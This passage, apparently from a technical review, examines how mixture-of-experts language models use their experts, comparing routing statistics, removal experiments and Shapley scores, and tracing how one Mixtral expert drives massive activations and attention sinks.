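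The lists of top experts hardly changed between domains. For each pair of domains, Wang and colleagues divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one, and the result averaged 0.87 in OLMoE. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 0.78, so most pairs of domains differed by one expert or none.

This does not necessarily contradict the even spread that Muennighoff and colleagues found on web text, because the two groups looked at different tokens. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's scores only at the last token of each question. Exam prompts often end in the same few characters whatever the subject, and a router that chooses experts by token would then choose the same ones every time. A penalty for uneven use does not prevent this, because it applies to all tokens together. The committee may therefore largely reflect token-based routing.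 Its members in OLMoE and Qwen3 repeatedly receive "the", "a", "Which", "Suppose" and question marks. Wang and colleagues conclude that committees anchor reasoning and syntax, but the counts show only that these experts process those words.

Membership also depends on how many experts the router selects. When Wang and colleagues reduced this number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39 per cent of the original members remained.

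Wang and colleagues call an expert's average routing weight its "Expert Contribution Index", although it shows what the router selects, not what would change without the expert. To test the effect of removing experts, they ran a separate experiment on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, barring the committee in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy fell from 39 per cent to 12, 9 and 3 per cent in three of the layers, and it gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The model clearly needs something that these committees supply. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committees with random groups, or with groups that run equally often, so the drop may be what happens whenever a layer loses most of its usual routing.

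### Domain experts and driver experts

The router may often select an expert for a subject even when that expert makes little difference to the answer. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked separately for experts selected often for a subject and experts that affect the answer in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. They tested the models on MMLU, school maths problems and the classification of emotions in television dialogue.

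Their "domain experts" are those that the router selects often and confidently for one kind of text. Each expert gets the score

$$S = (1 - H)\,A$$

where $A$ is how often the router selects it in that domain and $H$ is the average of $-p \log p$, with $p$ its routing weight. The second quantity is meant to be low when the router is certain. But $-p \log p$ is also low when $p$ is close to zero. With natural logarithms, an expert that the router always selects with a weight of 0.5 scores 0.65, while one that it always selects with a weight of only 0.05 scores 0.85. The measure can therefore rank an expert that barely affects the layer's output above one that supplies half of it.

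To find "driver experts", Hu and colleagues changed the router's scores by a fixed amount and compared the model's predictions before and after. If $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ in the two runs, the difference is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they diverge. This is an intervention, so it is better evidence of influence than any count. It measures how sensitive the predictions are to an expert's routing weight, though, and a large value could mean that the expert was helping or that it was getting in the way.

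The two kinds of expert receive different words. On MMLU, domain experts are associated with "revolution", "treaty" and "hypertension", and driver experts with "what", "how" and "because". Hu and colleagues multiplied the router's scores for each kind by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On the emotion test, Mixtral's accuracy rose from 51.4 per cent to 54.6 per cent when they raised the scores for domain experts, and to 56.9 per cent when they raised those for driver experts. Lowering the scores for either kind reduced accuracy to between 43 and 44 per cent, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which kind.

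These results show that the routing weights of the chosen experts matter, but they are weak evidence for two distinct kinds of expert. On the maths problems, raising domain experts and raising driver experts gave identical accuracies in all three models, which suggests that the two sets largely coincide or that a row of results was copied by mistake. The published comparisons include no randomly chosen experts. Multiplying a score by 1.2 raises it only if the score is positive.

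### Testing whether the statistics predict removal

Engineers who prune experts to save memory often rank them by routing statistics alone, delete the lowest-ranked and train the model a little more to recover lost performance. Engmann and colleagues tested the assumption behind this ranking, that higher-ranked experts matter more to the model's predictions.

They examined four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average routing weight when it runs, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They tested each statistic in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for 60 cells in total. In each cell, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they zeroed the output of the selected expert with the highest value of the statistic and recorded the change in loss. They then did the same for the one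 with the lowest value and subtracted the second change from the first. If the statistic predicts importance, the difference should be positive on average.

The result is a Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

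A cell had to pass two tests. One was a t-test on the average, with a threshold of $p < 0.0025$ to allow for the 20 cells in each model. The other was a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size so that a few extreme positions carry less weight. None of the 60 cells passed, and every effect was below 0.23. (The abstract that Engmann and colleagues published on the conference website gives a limit of 0.17, which some of the effects in their own tables exceed.)

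To check whether the experiment was simply too small to detect anything, they ran a control that ranked the experts by their routing weight at the token under test instead of by their average over the whole text. In OLMoE's last layer this gave an effect of 0.231, with $p = 0.0013$. No other layer in any of the models passed. Since the control used the same number of positions, they argue that the experiment could detect a real effect.

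The contrast between the control and the best of the ordinary statistics is thinner than their summary suggests:

| Ranking and place | $d$ | 95% interval | t-test $p$ (threshold) | Wilcoxon $p$ | Verdict of Engmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations, last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.222 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.002 (0.0025) | 0.036 | Noise |
| Routing weight at the token, last layer of OLMoE | 0.231 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 0.0013 (0.01) | 0.019 | Real signal |

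Both results pass the t-test, but neither meets the corrected threshold on the Wilcoxon test, so a reader who dismisses one has reason to be cautious about the other.

The experiment was also too small to detect weak effects. With 200 positions, an effect must reach about 0.22 to pass the t-test at the stricter threshold. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, but 44 of the 60 are positive. For activation size, 14 of 15 are positive, with an average of about 0.065. The cells may not be independent, so this is only a hint. If the effect is real, activation size would identify the more important expert at about 53 positions in 100, which is hardly enough to be useful for choosing experts. Engmann and colleagues note that their intervals are wide, and they claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

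The weight at the token itself might do better, plausibly because it carries some information about how much an expert adds, though not about whether later layers use it. Lo and colleagues ran all of Mixtral's experts on the same tokens and found that the two the router selects usually have the longest output vectors. The pattern was weaker in DeepSeekMoE and absent in Grok-1. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Engmann and colleagues found that experts with higher routing weights change the residual stream more, although this is partly because the routing weight multiplies the expert's output.

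### Removing up to seven of eight

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from OLMoE, starting with the one that had the highest routing weight. They used 500 positions for each combination of layer and number of experts removed. The table gives the average rise in loss for four of the six layers they tested.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
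|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 in loss multiplies the probability of the right token by 0.92, and a rise of 0.431 multiplies it by 0.65. Losing seven of the eight active experts in layer 9 raises the loss about as much as losing a single one in the last layer.

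The averages don't show how much the effect of removing seven experts varies between positions. Even in the last layer, the median rise in loss is below 0.02, so the removal makes little difference at half of the positions. At one position in twenty, however, the loss rises by 2.6 or more, which cuts the probability of the right token to a fourteenth or less. Some positions are also badly affected in earlier layers. In layer 9, the right token loses at least half of its probability at one position in twenty.

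Muennighoff and colleagues inferred that OLMoE's experts have little redundancy, because few pairs of experts often run together and different experts receive different text. Yet at most positions in the early layers, the model can evidently do without nearly all the active experts. That could be because the experts duplicate each other, or because early experts move the residual stream so little that their outputs don't matter.

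### Why pruning can still work

These removals explain how pruning can succeed with a poor ranking. If removing almost any choice of experts in the early layers does little harm, a ranking that picks them no better than chance will still look good. Further training after pruning also repairs some of the damage. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning succeeds for this reason, not because the statistics identify experts that individual tokens can do without.

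Frequency of use also helps predict how much deleting an expert will raise the total loss over all text. Their design could not show this because they compared only experts that were running at the same token. Suppose removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.01 at each token that uses it, and the router selects one for 20 per cent of tokens and the other for 2 per cent. Deleting the first raises the average loss per token by 0.002, and deleting the second raises it by 0.0002. Frequency does not help predict the harm at a given token here, but it correctly identifies which expert is less harmful to delete. If an expert never runs on a kind of text, it can be deleted without raising the loss on that text, and counting alone is enough to establish this.

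Pruning also differs from the experiment in scale. Engmann and colleagues silenced one expert at one position, or several in one layer, while pruning removes experts from many layers and for every token, so small errors can build up. The three models they tested run between 6.7 and 12.5 per cent of the experts in a layer for each token. Mixtral runs a quarter, or two experts, so removing one of them takes away half of the networks that would have processed the token. Engmann and colleagues leave open whether routing statistics are a better guide there.

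## Removal experiments: how much each expert contributes

Removing an expert and running the model again directly measures the expert's contribution, regardless of how often the router selects it. Dixit and colleagues did this for all 256 experts in Mixtral, which Engmann and colleagues' audit had left out, and estimated each expert's Shapley value on nine subtasks.

### Scoring Mixtral's 256 experts

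Exact Shapley values would require running the model with every possible set of experts, so Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 random orderings of the experts. For each ordering, they removed the experts in that order, going from the full model to one with no experts in 256 steps. The change in score when an expert is removed is one sample of its contribution, and the average of its 1,000 samples estimates its Shapley value.

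That makes about 256,000 damaged versions of Mixtral. The experiment took nine days on one GPU, or about three seconds per version. To keep it that short, Dixit and colleagues used only a few items for each subtask and stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which shrinks Mixtral from about 94 gigabytes to about 24.

Small tests make the scores coarse. On a test of 30 items, for example, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the full model got every item right and the model without experts got none right, the 256 values would add up to 100 points and average 0.4. Most samples for a typical expert would then be zero, and a few would be jumps of 3.3 points or more. Using more orderings reduces the sampling noise, but every ordering uses the same few items, so an expert that happens to matter for two of them will keep a high score. The top and bottom of the ranking are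 therefore more trustworthy than the order in the middle.

Experts in the early layers contributed to every subtask. In later layers, the important experts differed between domains, and some were specific to a language. Arithmetic drew on experts in the middle layers.

An earlier experiment supports the finding about early layers. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports the effects of disabling one expert at a time in Chinese-Mixtral, a version of Mixtral further trained on Chinese text. Disabling experts in the lower layers did the most damage to both the model's scores on a Chinese exam and its prediction of ordinary text. Disabling experts in the middle layers did the least, but this doesn't contradict Dixit and colleagues because neither test isolated arithmetic. Disabling some experts in the upper layers, such as expert 7 in layer 27, raised the exam score.

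Dixit and colleagues suggest that early experts do general-purpose processing. The position of these experts could also explain the result. Every later layer works on a vector that the early layers have already changed, so removing even an early expert that does something narrow could disturb everything after it. Early layers are also not the most fragile in every model. In the layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, losing most of the active experts did far less harm on average in the early and middle layers than in the last one.

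### What the scores are good for

Dixit and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted how much accuracy the model would lose on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, when experts were removed. The model started at about 65 per cent accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts, more than a quarter of the total, reduced accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single top-scoring expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

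Taking out the 40 experts did far more harm than taking out the 70, whereas we would expect the opposite if the ranking carried no information. The scores therefore clearly separate experts that Mixtral needs for these problems from experts it can mostly do without. This intervention provides good evidence about how much the experts contribute.

Engineers can use such a ranking to decide which experts to delete, and the choice of ranking matters more as they delete more. Song and Zheng (2026) found this in *RAZOR* when they compared several pruning scores on nine benchmarks. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 44.8 points before pruning. When they deleted a quarter of its experts, it averaged 40.4 if they chose the least frequently used ones and 44.5 if they used their own score, which estimates how much each deletion changes the layer's output. When they deleted half, it averaged 27.9 using frequency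 and 40.1 using their score.

An expert that contributes little on one test may still be needed for another. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed a quarter of the experts from three models and replaced each with its average output. The models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5 to 65 per cent of their GSM8K score and at most 17 per cent of their score on writing code.

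Contribution scores also help researchers compare tasks and decide which experts to study first. If the same experts rank highly for addition and subtraction, the model may compute both in partly the same way, or both tasks may just require it to read digits. Mixtral's experts contain about 3.7 million neurons in total, too many to trace one by one, so researchers can use the ranking to pick a few experts to start with.

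### Redundancy or routing errors

Dixit and colleagues offer two explanations for why the low-scoring experts matter so little. One is redundancy, where other experts can do the same work. The other is routing errors, where the router sends tokens to experts that don't suit them, so removing those experts does little harm. A third possibility is that the low-scoring experts are useful for text that the subtasks don't include.

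All three would produce low scores, and the scores alone cannot tell them apart.

Accuracy on GSM8K did not collapse without the 70 experts, so the other 186 must still be able to do most of what these problems require. They may duplicate the work of the 70, or the problems may never have needed that work.

To test for redundancy, a researcher has to remove experts together and compare the loss with the losses from removing each one separately. Pruning research shows that joint effects matter, but not what kind they are. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of experts as well as single ones. For each pair, they multiplied the lengths of the two experts' weighted outputs and averaged the product over the tokens on which both experts run. In GLM-4.5-Air, these pair terms were on average 33 per cent as large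 as the terms for single experts. When they pruned half of the experts from three models, their method had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, ahead of 2.42 for REAP, an established method that scores each expert by the average length of its weighted output.

However, a product of lengths is never negative, so it can't identify backups, whose interaction is negative. Two experts with long outputs get a large pair term whether they duplicate, complement or cancel each other. The result supports choosing experts jointly, but it does not show how much of Mixtral is redundant.

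Routing errors are easier to test, because a researcher can force a different choice of experts and see whether the prediction improves. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in four newer models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They took each model's own correct solutions to maths problems and examined them one token at a time. At a given layer, they replaced the router's selection with 32 alternative sets of the same size, all drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the solution's next token with each set.

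In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model was confident about 79 per cent of the tokens whichever experts ran, so changing the selection hardly mattered for them. On the 7 per cent where the alternative selections gave the right token an average probability of 50 per cent or less, the router's selection was the best of the 33 selections only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick. The router's selection gave the right token an average probability of 40 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the best alternative.

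The second figure overstates what a better router could achieve, because Yoon and colleagues already knew the correct answer when they picked the best alternative. They therefore also retrained the last layer's router, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This improved results on competition maths in both models they tried, so a router can learn to avoid at least some of the errors.

Routing errors therefore occur, but Yoon and colleagues did not test Mixtral, so their results don't show that such errors explain its low-scoring experts. Routing errors could explain why disabling expert 7 in layer 27 of Chinese-Mixtral improved performance, but the expert could also be useful for other text and harmful on this exam. To decide between the explanations, a researcher could remove one of the 70 experts together with the experts most similar to it. If performance fell by much more than the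 sum of the drops from removing each expert separately, that would indicate redundancy. Sending the expert's current tokens to other experts instead, with everything else fixed, would show whether the router had a better choice.

### Most samples come from damaged models

When an expert is removed in a random ordering, the number of other experts already missing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. In half of the comparisons, at least 128 others are missing. The comparison between the intact model and the model without this one expert matters most to someone using Mixtral, but it occurs in about four of every 1,000 orderings.

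Many of the other samples probably contain little information. Removing the top 40 experts brought GSM8K accuracy to zero, and a random half of the experts includes about 20 of those 40. If the model already fails every item, removing one more expert can't lower the score. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applied Shapley values to single neurons, saves computing time by assuming that further removals have no effect once a network's performance falls below a threshold. It also concentrates later samples on the neurons whose place among the top few is still uncertain.

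The damaged models are relevant to some questions. An engineer who intends to delete half of the experts wants to know what each one contributes when many others are missing, and removing a single expert from the intact model reveals little about that. But a Shapley value combines an expert's contributions to the intact and damaged models in fixed proportions.

*SHAPE* (2026) avoids the unrealistic combinations by using only the sets of experts that the router selects on a task. It estimates how replaceable an expert is from how often its partners run without it. But this estimate relies entirely on routing records, and that kind of observational evidence failed to predict the effects of removal in Engmann and colleagues' tests.

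### Zeroing, rescaling and rerouting

Researchers use "removal" for at least three interventions. Zeroing sets the expert's output to zero and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Rescaling also raises the routing weights of the remaining selected experts so that they again sum to 1. Rerouting replaces the removed expert with the next-ranked one, usually with rescaled weights.

Song and Zheng work out what happens to the layer's output. Let $c$ be the intact output, and let the removed expert have routing weight $w_i$ and output $f_i$. Zeroing changes the layer's output by

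$$w_i \lVert f_i \rVert$$

while rescaling changes it by

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,\lVert f_i - c \rVert$$

The effect of zeroing an expert depends on the norm of its output, while the effect of rescaling depends on how far that output lies from the mixture of all the selected experts' outputs. An expert whose output has a large norm but lies close to that mixture therefore looks important under zeroing and replaceable under rescaling.

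In one of their examples, three experts have equal weights and output the single numbers 8, 3 and 10, so the layer outputs 7. Suppose also that a fourth expert is next in line, has almost the same router score and would output 10. The table gives the change in the layer's output after each removal.

| Output of removed expert | Zeroing | Rescaling | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.67 | **0.50** | 0.67 |
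| 3 | **1.00** | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.50 | **0.00** |

The least harmful removal, in bold, is a different expert in every column.

Zeroing, rescaling and rerouting differ widely in their effects when a model selects only two experts. Ali and colleagues give an example in which a router following Mixtral's rule assigns the two experts weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Zeroing the first leaves the second at 0.43. Rescaling raises the second to 1, which more than doubles its output. Rerouting gives the second 0.60 and adds a previously unselected expert with 0.40.

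Ali and colleagues also measured how much the routing weights matter in real models. They removed the same experts and rerouted tokens to the same survivors, changing only the scale of the weights. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained without making the selected weights sum to 1, rescaling the survivors' weights lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points. In two models whose training did include that step, as Mixtral's did, rescaling raised accuracy by about 2 points when half of the experts were removed. A researcher who uses a single rescaling rule to compare removals across models may therefore measure the effect of a mismatch with training as well as the effect of losing the experts.

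Dixit and colleagues' removals are most naturally read as zeroing, because they remove experts in order until the model has none left. Rescaling and rerouting break down well before that point. With a random half of the experts missing, about one of Mixtral's 32 layers has fewer than the two experts its router must select. Once a layer is empty, there is nothing to rescale or reroute to, but zeroing is still well defined and means that the layer adds nothing.

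A pruned model normally reroutes tokens from missing experts to the remaining ones. If 70 missing experts were spread evenly over Mixtral's layers and the router used all experts equally, a token would lose at least one of its two experts in about 16 of the 32 layers. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) describes the resulting mixture of surviving and substitute experts as the most common situation after pruning. Scores from zeroing can still help rank experts for pruning, but they don't measure the effect of this rerouting. *FN-Prune* (2026) acknowledges the same mismatch in its own method, which scores an expert with the routes and weights fixed, although both will change in the pruned model.

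Some engineers replace a removed expert's output with an estimate of it. *GEAR²* (2026) keeps the original routing weights and compensates for the missing term in the layer's sum. The simplest estimate is the expert's average output. Unlike zeroing, this replacement can show whether the model needed only a constant contribution from the expert or something the expert calculated from the particular token. If the average restores the model's performance, the constant was enough. This would happen with an expert that only keeps a quantity in range, but not with one that adds digits. When half of OLMoE's experts were replaced with their averages, average accuracy was 49 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the intact model, so those experts must together supply a good deal that varies with the input.

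### Compensation by later layers

Even with a precise rule for the layer itself, the measured effect of a removal includes how later layers respond. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer increased its effect on the answer. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), which some researchers had suspected was the cause. If a second layer makes up for most of the loss, the first appears unimportant even though it was supplying the answer in the intact model.

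*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for self-repair in a model's last feed-forward layer. In one case, the thousand most responsive neurons accounted for about half of the total change after a removal, and many others each contributed a little of the rest. This suggested that several mechanisms were acting together.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this is not a response to damage at all. They gave four dense models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they turned it down in steps. On their scale $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later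 neuron $r$ to the right verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later neuron is a counterweight that always opposes the earlier signal. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1. The neuron contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compares only these two states would think a backup had switched on, although the neuron followed the same rule throughout. With the signal at half strength, the counterweight contributes 0.5, whereas a backup that waits for a failure would stay at 0 until the signal dropped far enough and then jump.

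Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two further settings well. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for neurons in general, because the evidence comes from one kind of task and Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity. The fitted lines hold only while the signal stays within its normal range.

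Removing whole components can't identify the mechanism here either. If the earlier neuron contributes 1 directly, the model scores 1 with either neuron or both, and 0 with neither. Two backups give the same scores, and therefore the same Shapley values and interaction. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires removing only part of the signal.

Mixture-of-experts models have another way to compensate, because routers in later layers may select different experts once the residual stream has changed. Nobody appears to have measured how much this or any other form of compensation contributes in these models.

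The rest of the model can fall well short of compensating for a missing expert. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with a different kind of router and very many experts in each layer. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of the expected answer by 34 per cent on prompts about time, and blocking another lowered it by 23 per cent on prompts about places. Also blocking up to 99 of the first expert's neighbours made no further difference. Blocking either of two other experts had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

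Engmann and colleagues come closest to a measurement in a standard model. For each of the 60 routed experts in a layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, they compared how far removing the expert moves the residual stream with "relative compensation", which they use to judge whether the expert's contribution reaches the logits. The two were unrelated in the first layer but had correlations of 0.28 to 0.39 in the four later layers they tested. In OLMoE, the relationship became strong only in the last layer. These correlations across experts don't identify any later component that compensated for the removal.

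A direct measurement would take two more runs for each removal. In the first, the researcher removes the expert but forces later routers to keep their original selections, so any difference from an ordinary removal comes from later rerouting. In the second, the researcher also holds the outputs of all later layers at their original values, which leaves only the expert's direct effect on the logits. The difference between these two runs is how much later layers contribute to the response when their expert selections stay fixed.

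## A single case: Mixtral's most important expert and what it does

One of Mixtral's 256 experts scored far higher than the rest in the Shapley study. A separate group of researchers has worked out much of what this kind of expert does, which makes it a good case for comparing a contribution score with a mechanism.

### The same expert in two studies

Dixit and colleagues found that one early layer contributed far more than any other, and that most of that layer's contribution came from a single expert, labelled Expert 3. It dominated arithmetic, language identification and the recall of capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the nine subtasks by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the other seven experts in its layer caused no significant drop.

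They took this as a sign of redundant experts. The other seven are dispensable on these tests, but they can't fully replace Expert 3, because then removing it would have done little harm.

Expert 3 may also weaken their case that early experts are general-purpose. They point out that the experts' scores in layers 0 to 5 correlate strongly between tasks. But a single expert with an extreme score on every task would produce a strong correlation even if the other 47 experts' scores in those layers were uncorrelated between tasks.

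Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, started from the experts' outputs instead of their effect on tasks. For each expert, they recorded the largest absolute value in its output. They call an expert a super expert if this value is in the top 0.5 per cent, is more than a tenth of the model's maximum, and occurs in a layer where extreme values enter the residual stream. Mixtral has only one, which they list as Layer 1 Expert 3. Its largest value was 5,600, and the next highest for any expert was 302. They found the same expert in the base and chat versions, on English, Chinese, maths and code, and when they loosened the thresholds.

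Both papers appear to count from zero. Dixit and colleagues say that they do, and they describe the expert's layer as the first but "not the initial input layer", which would make it layer 1. Su and colleagues number the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0 to 47, and their list for DeepSeek-R1 includes an Expert 0. Both labels should therefore refer to the fourth expert in Mixtral's second layer. This is an inference, since neither paper makes the connection. The main reason to doubt the match is that Dixit and colleagues also call this expert "the third expert", which taken literally would be Expert 2. But two unrelated methods would identify the same one of Mixtral's 256 experts by chance only once in 256 times.

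Su and colleagues also removed the expert from the base version of Mixtral by skipping it whenever the router selected it. For comparison, they removed a random expert and averaged five such runs.

| Test | Intact | Without Expert 3 | Without a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 57.32 | 24.34 | 58.15 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.83 | 42.47 | 68.08 |
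| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 76.56 | 57.22 | 76.16 |

Removing random experts from the same layer was also harmless, with an average of 67.68.

Su and colleagues single out mathematical reasoning as especially affected, because GSM8K lost the largest share of its score. However, a model can guess a quarter of MMLU answers and half of WinoGrande answers correctly, but almost no GSM8K answers. If we count only the points above guessing, the damage is not specific to maths, since Mixtral lost 58 per cent of those points on GSM8K, 59 per cent on MMLU and 73 per cent on WinoGrande.

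The GSM8K loss in the table is far larger than the loss of about 14 per cent that Dixit and colleagues found for a single top-scoring expert. They don't name that expert, and they used a compressed chat version of the model, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### From the first token to an attention sink

Expert 3 probably affects the rest of the model through attention. For each token, an attention head calculates three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted average of the values to the current token's vector. In many heads, most of the weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*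 (2026) points out that sinks persist even in random sequences of tokens, so the token's meaning can't be what attracts the weight.

Su and colleagues traced how super experts create these sinks, mostly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has three super experts in layers 1, 2 and 3. The process begins when the router gives these experts exceptionally high scores for the first token, whereas it spreads its scores more evenly for other tokens.

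The expert then turns the token's vector $x$ into an output using three matrices:

$$E(x) = W_{down}\bigl(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\bigr)$$

Each neuron takes two weighted sums of $x$, passes one through the function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by the other ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). The last matrix, $W_{down}$, converts the neurons' values into the output vector. Su and colleagues found one outlying weight in this matrix in each of Qwen3's super experts, connecting a single neuron to dimension 940 of the residual stream. Because all three experts write to this dimension, its value grows over three layers.

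A large weight is only part of the explanation, since the neuron itself must also have a large value. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how this happens in a dense model, Llama 2 7B. For the neurons responsible, the two weighted sums measure almost the same direction $s$, and $\sigma$ barely changes its input. The output in an affected dimension is then roughly

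$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a large constant. Because of the square, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to $s$ produces a hundred times as much output as one of the same length with a similarity of 0.09. Most tokens' vectors are nearly unrelated to $s$ and produce almost nothing.

The first token's vector points towards $s$ because of the token's position. The token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every attention head puts all its weight on the token itself, and the attention layer applies the same matrix to its vector in every text. This matrix turns almost any token's vector towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens first, 31,887 of them produced the extreme values.

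The extreme values then remain in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations and measured them in several models, including Mixtral. Mixtral's largest was about 7,100, compared with a median of 0.3, and they occurred in only two of the 4,096 dimensions, 2070 and 3398. In the dense models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, the middle layers add too little to these values to change them much. One or a few layers near the end then cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

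Before a layer uses a token's vector, it divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. Mixtral's two largest values were 7,100 and 5,296. If they belong to the same token, that token's vector has a root mean square of about 138. Dividing by it reduces the two values to 51 and 38, and a typical entry of 0.3 to 0.002. This removes nearly everything that distinguished the token from others, so an attention head calculates almost the same key for it in every text. During training, many heads come to produce queries that match this key.

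Suppose an attention head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0. Softmax then gives the first token 60 per cent of the weight and each of the others 0.4 per cent. The first token is a sink, and a sink's value vector is usually short, so the head adds little to the current token. If the first token's score falls to 0, every token gets about 1 per cent, and the head adds two and a half times as much from each ordinary token. When this happens in many heads and layers, later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

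Su and colleagues tested the connection by removing Qwen3's three super experts. The massive activations disappeared, and in most layers attention to the first token fell by about 90 per cent or more. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model repeated the same phrases until it reached the length limit, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0 to 1.4.

A large output alone doesn't make an expert this important. Some experts in Qwen3's last layer also produce extreme values, but removing three of them raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) only from 8.70 to 8.71. Removing the three super experts raised it to 59.86. The last layer's values come too late to affect attention.

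### Which steps researchers have shown in Mixtral

| Step | Mixtral | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router strongly favours the expert for the first token | Not reported | Shown | No router |
| Outlying weights produce the extreme output | Not reported | Shown | Shown |
| One or a few experts have extreme outputs | 5,600 (next expert: 302) | 744, 540 and 430 (next expert: 63.5) | No experts, but one or two early feed-forward networks do this |
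| The residual stream has massive activations | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Removing the experts eliminates these activations | Not reported | Shown | No experts |
| Removing the experts weakens attention sinks | Not reported | About 90 per cent | No experts |
| Removing the experts lowers test scores | 67.84 to 49.38 | 70.22 to 55.00 | No experts |

For Mixtral, researchers have shown the expert's extreme output, the massive activations, and the damage from removing the expert. The steps linking these findings are inferred from Qwen3 and dense models. The inference is reasonable because the pattern recurs across models from different companies, but two results from Mixtral itself complicate it.

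Sun, Chen and colleagues found Mixtral's massive activations on the first token, but also on punctuation and on some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", mostly near the start of a text. An account based only on the first token is therefore incomplete for Mixtral. When the researchers put the special beginning-of-text marker in front of the text, some of the massive activations moved to it.

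The other is how well Mixtral still works without Expert 3. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set Llama 2 7B's massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, its perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity. Removing Expert 3 raised Mixtral's only from 3.84 to 6.23. Either some of Mixtral's massive activations remain after the removal, or Mixtral depends on them less than Llama 2 7B does. Measuring Mixtral's residual stream and attention weights after the removal would show which, and would fill two of the gaps in the table.

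### An expert that sums depend on without adding

Expert 3 ranks high for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and without it Mixtral loses more than half its score on school maths. A researcher with only these results might reasonably call it an arithmetic expert.

This would probably be wrong, because a token's vector in Mixtral can include information about earlier tokens but not later ones. When Expert 3 processes the first token of a prompt that ends in 3 + 4, its input contains neither number. Its output would be the same if the prompt ended in 3 + 5, so it can't be adding the numbers at that point. Heads in later layers do attend to the digits, but they need a sink to work as they did in training.

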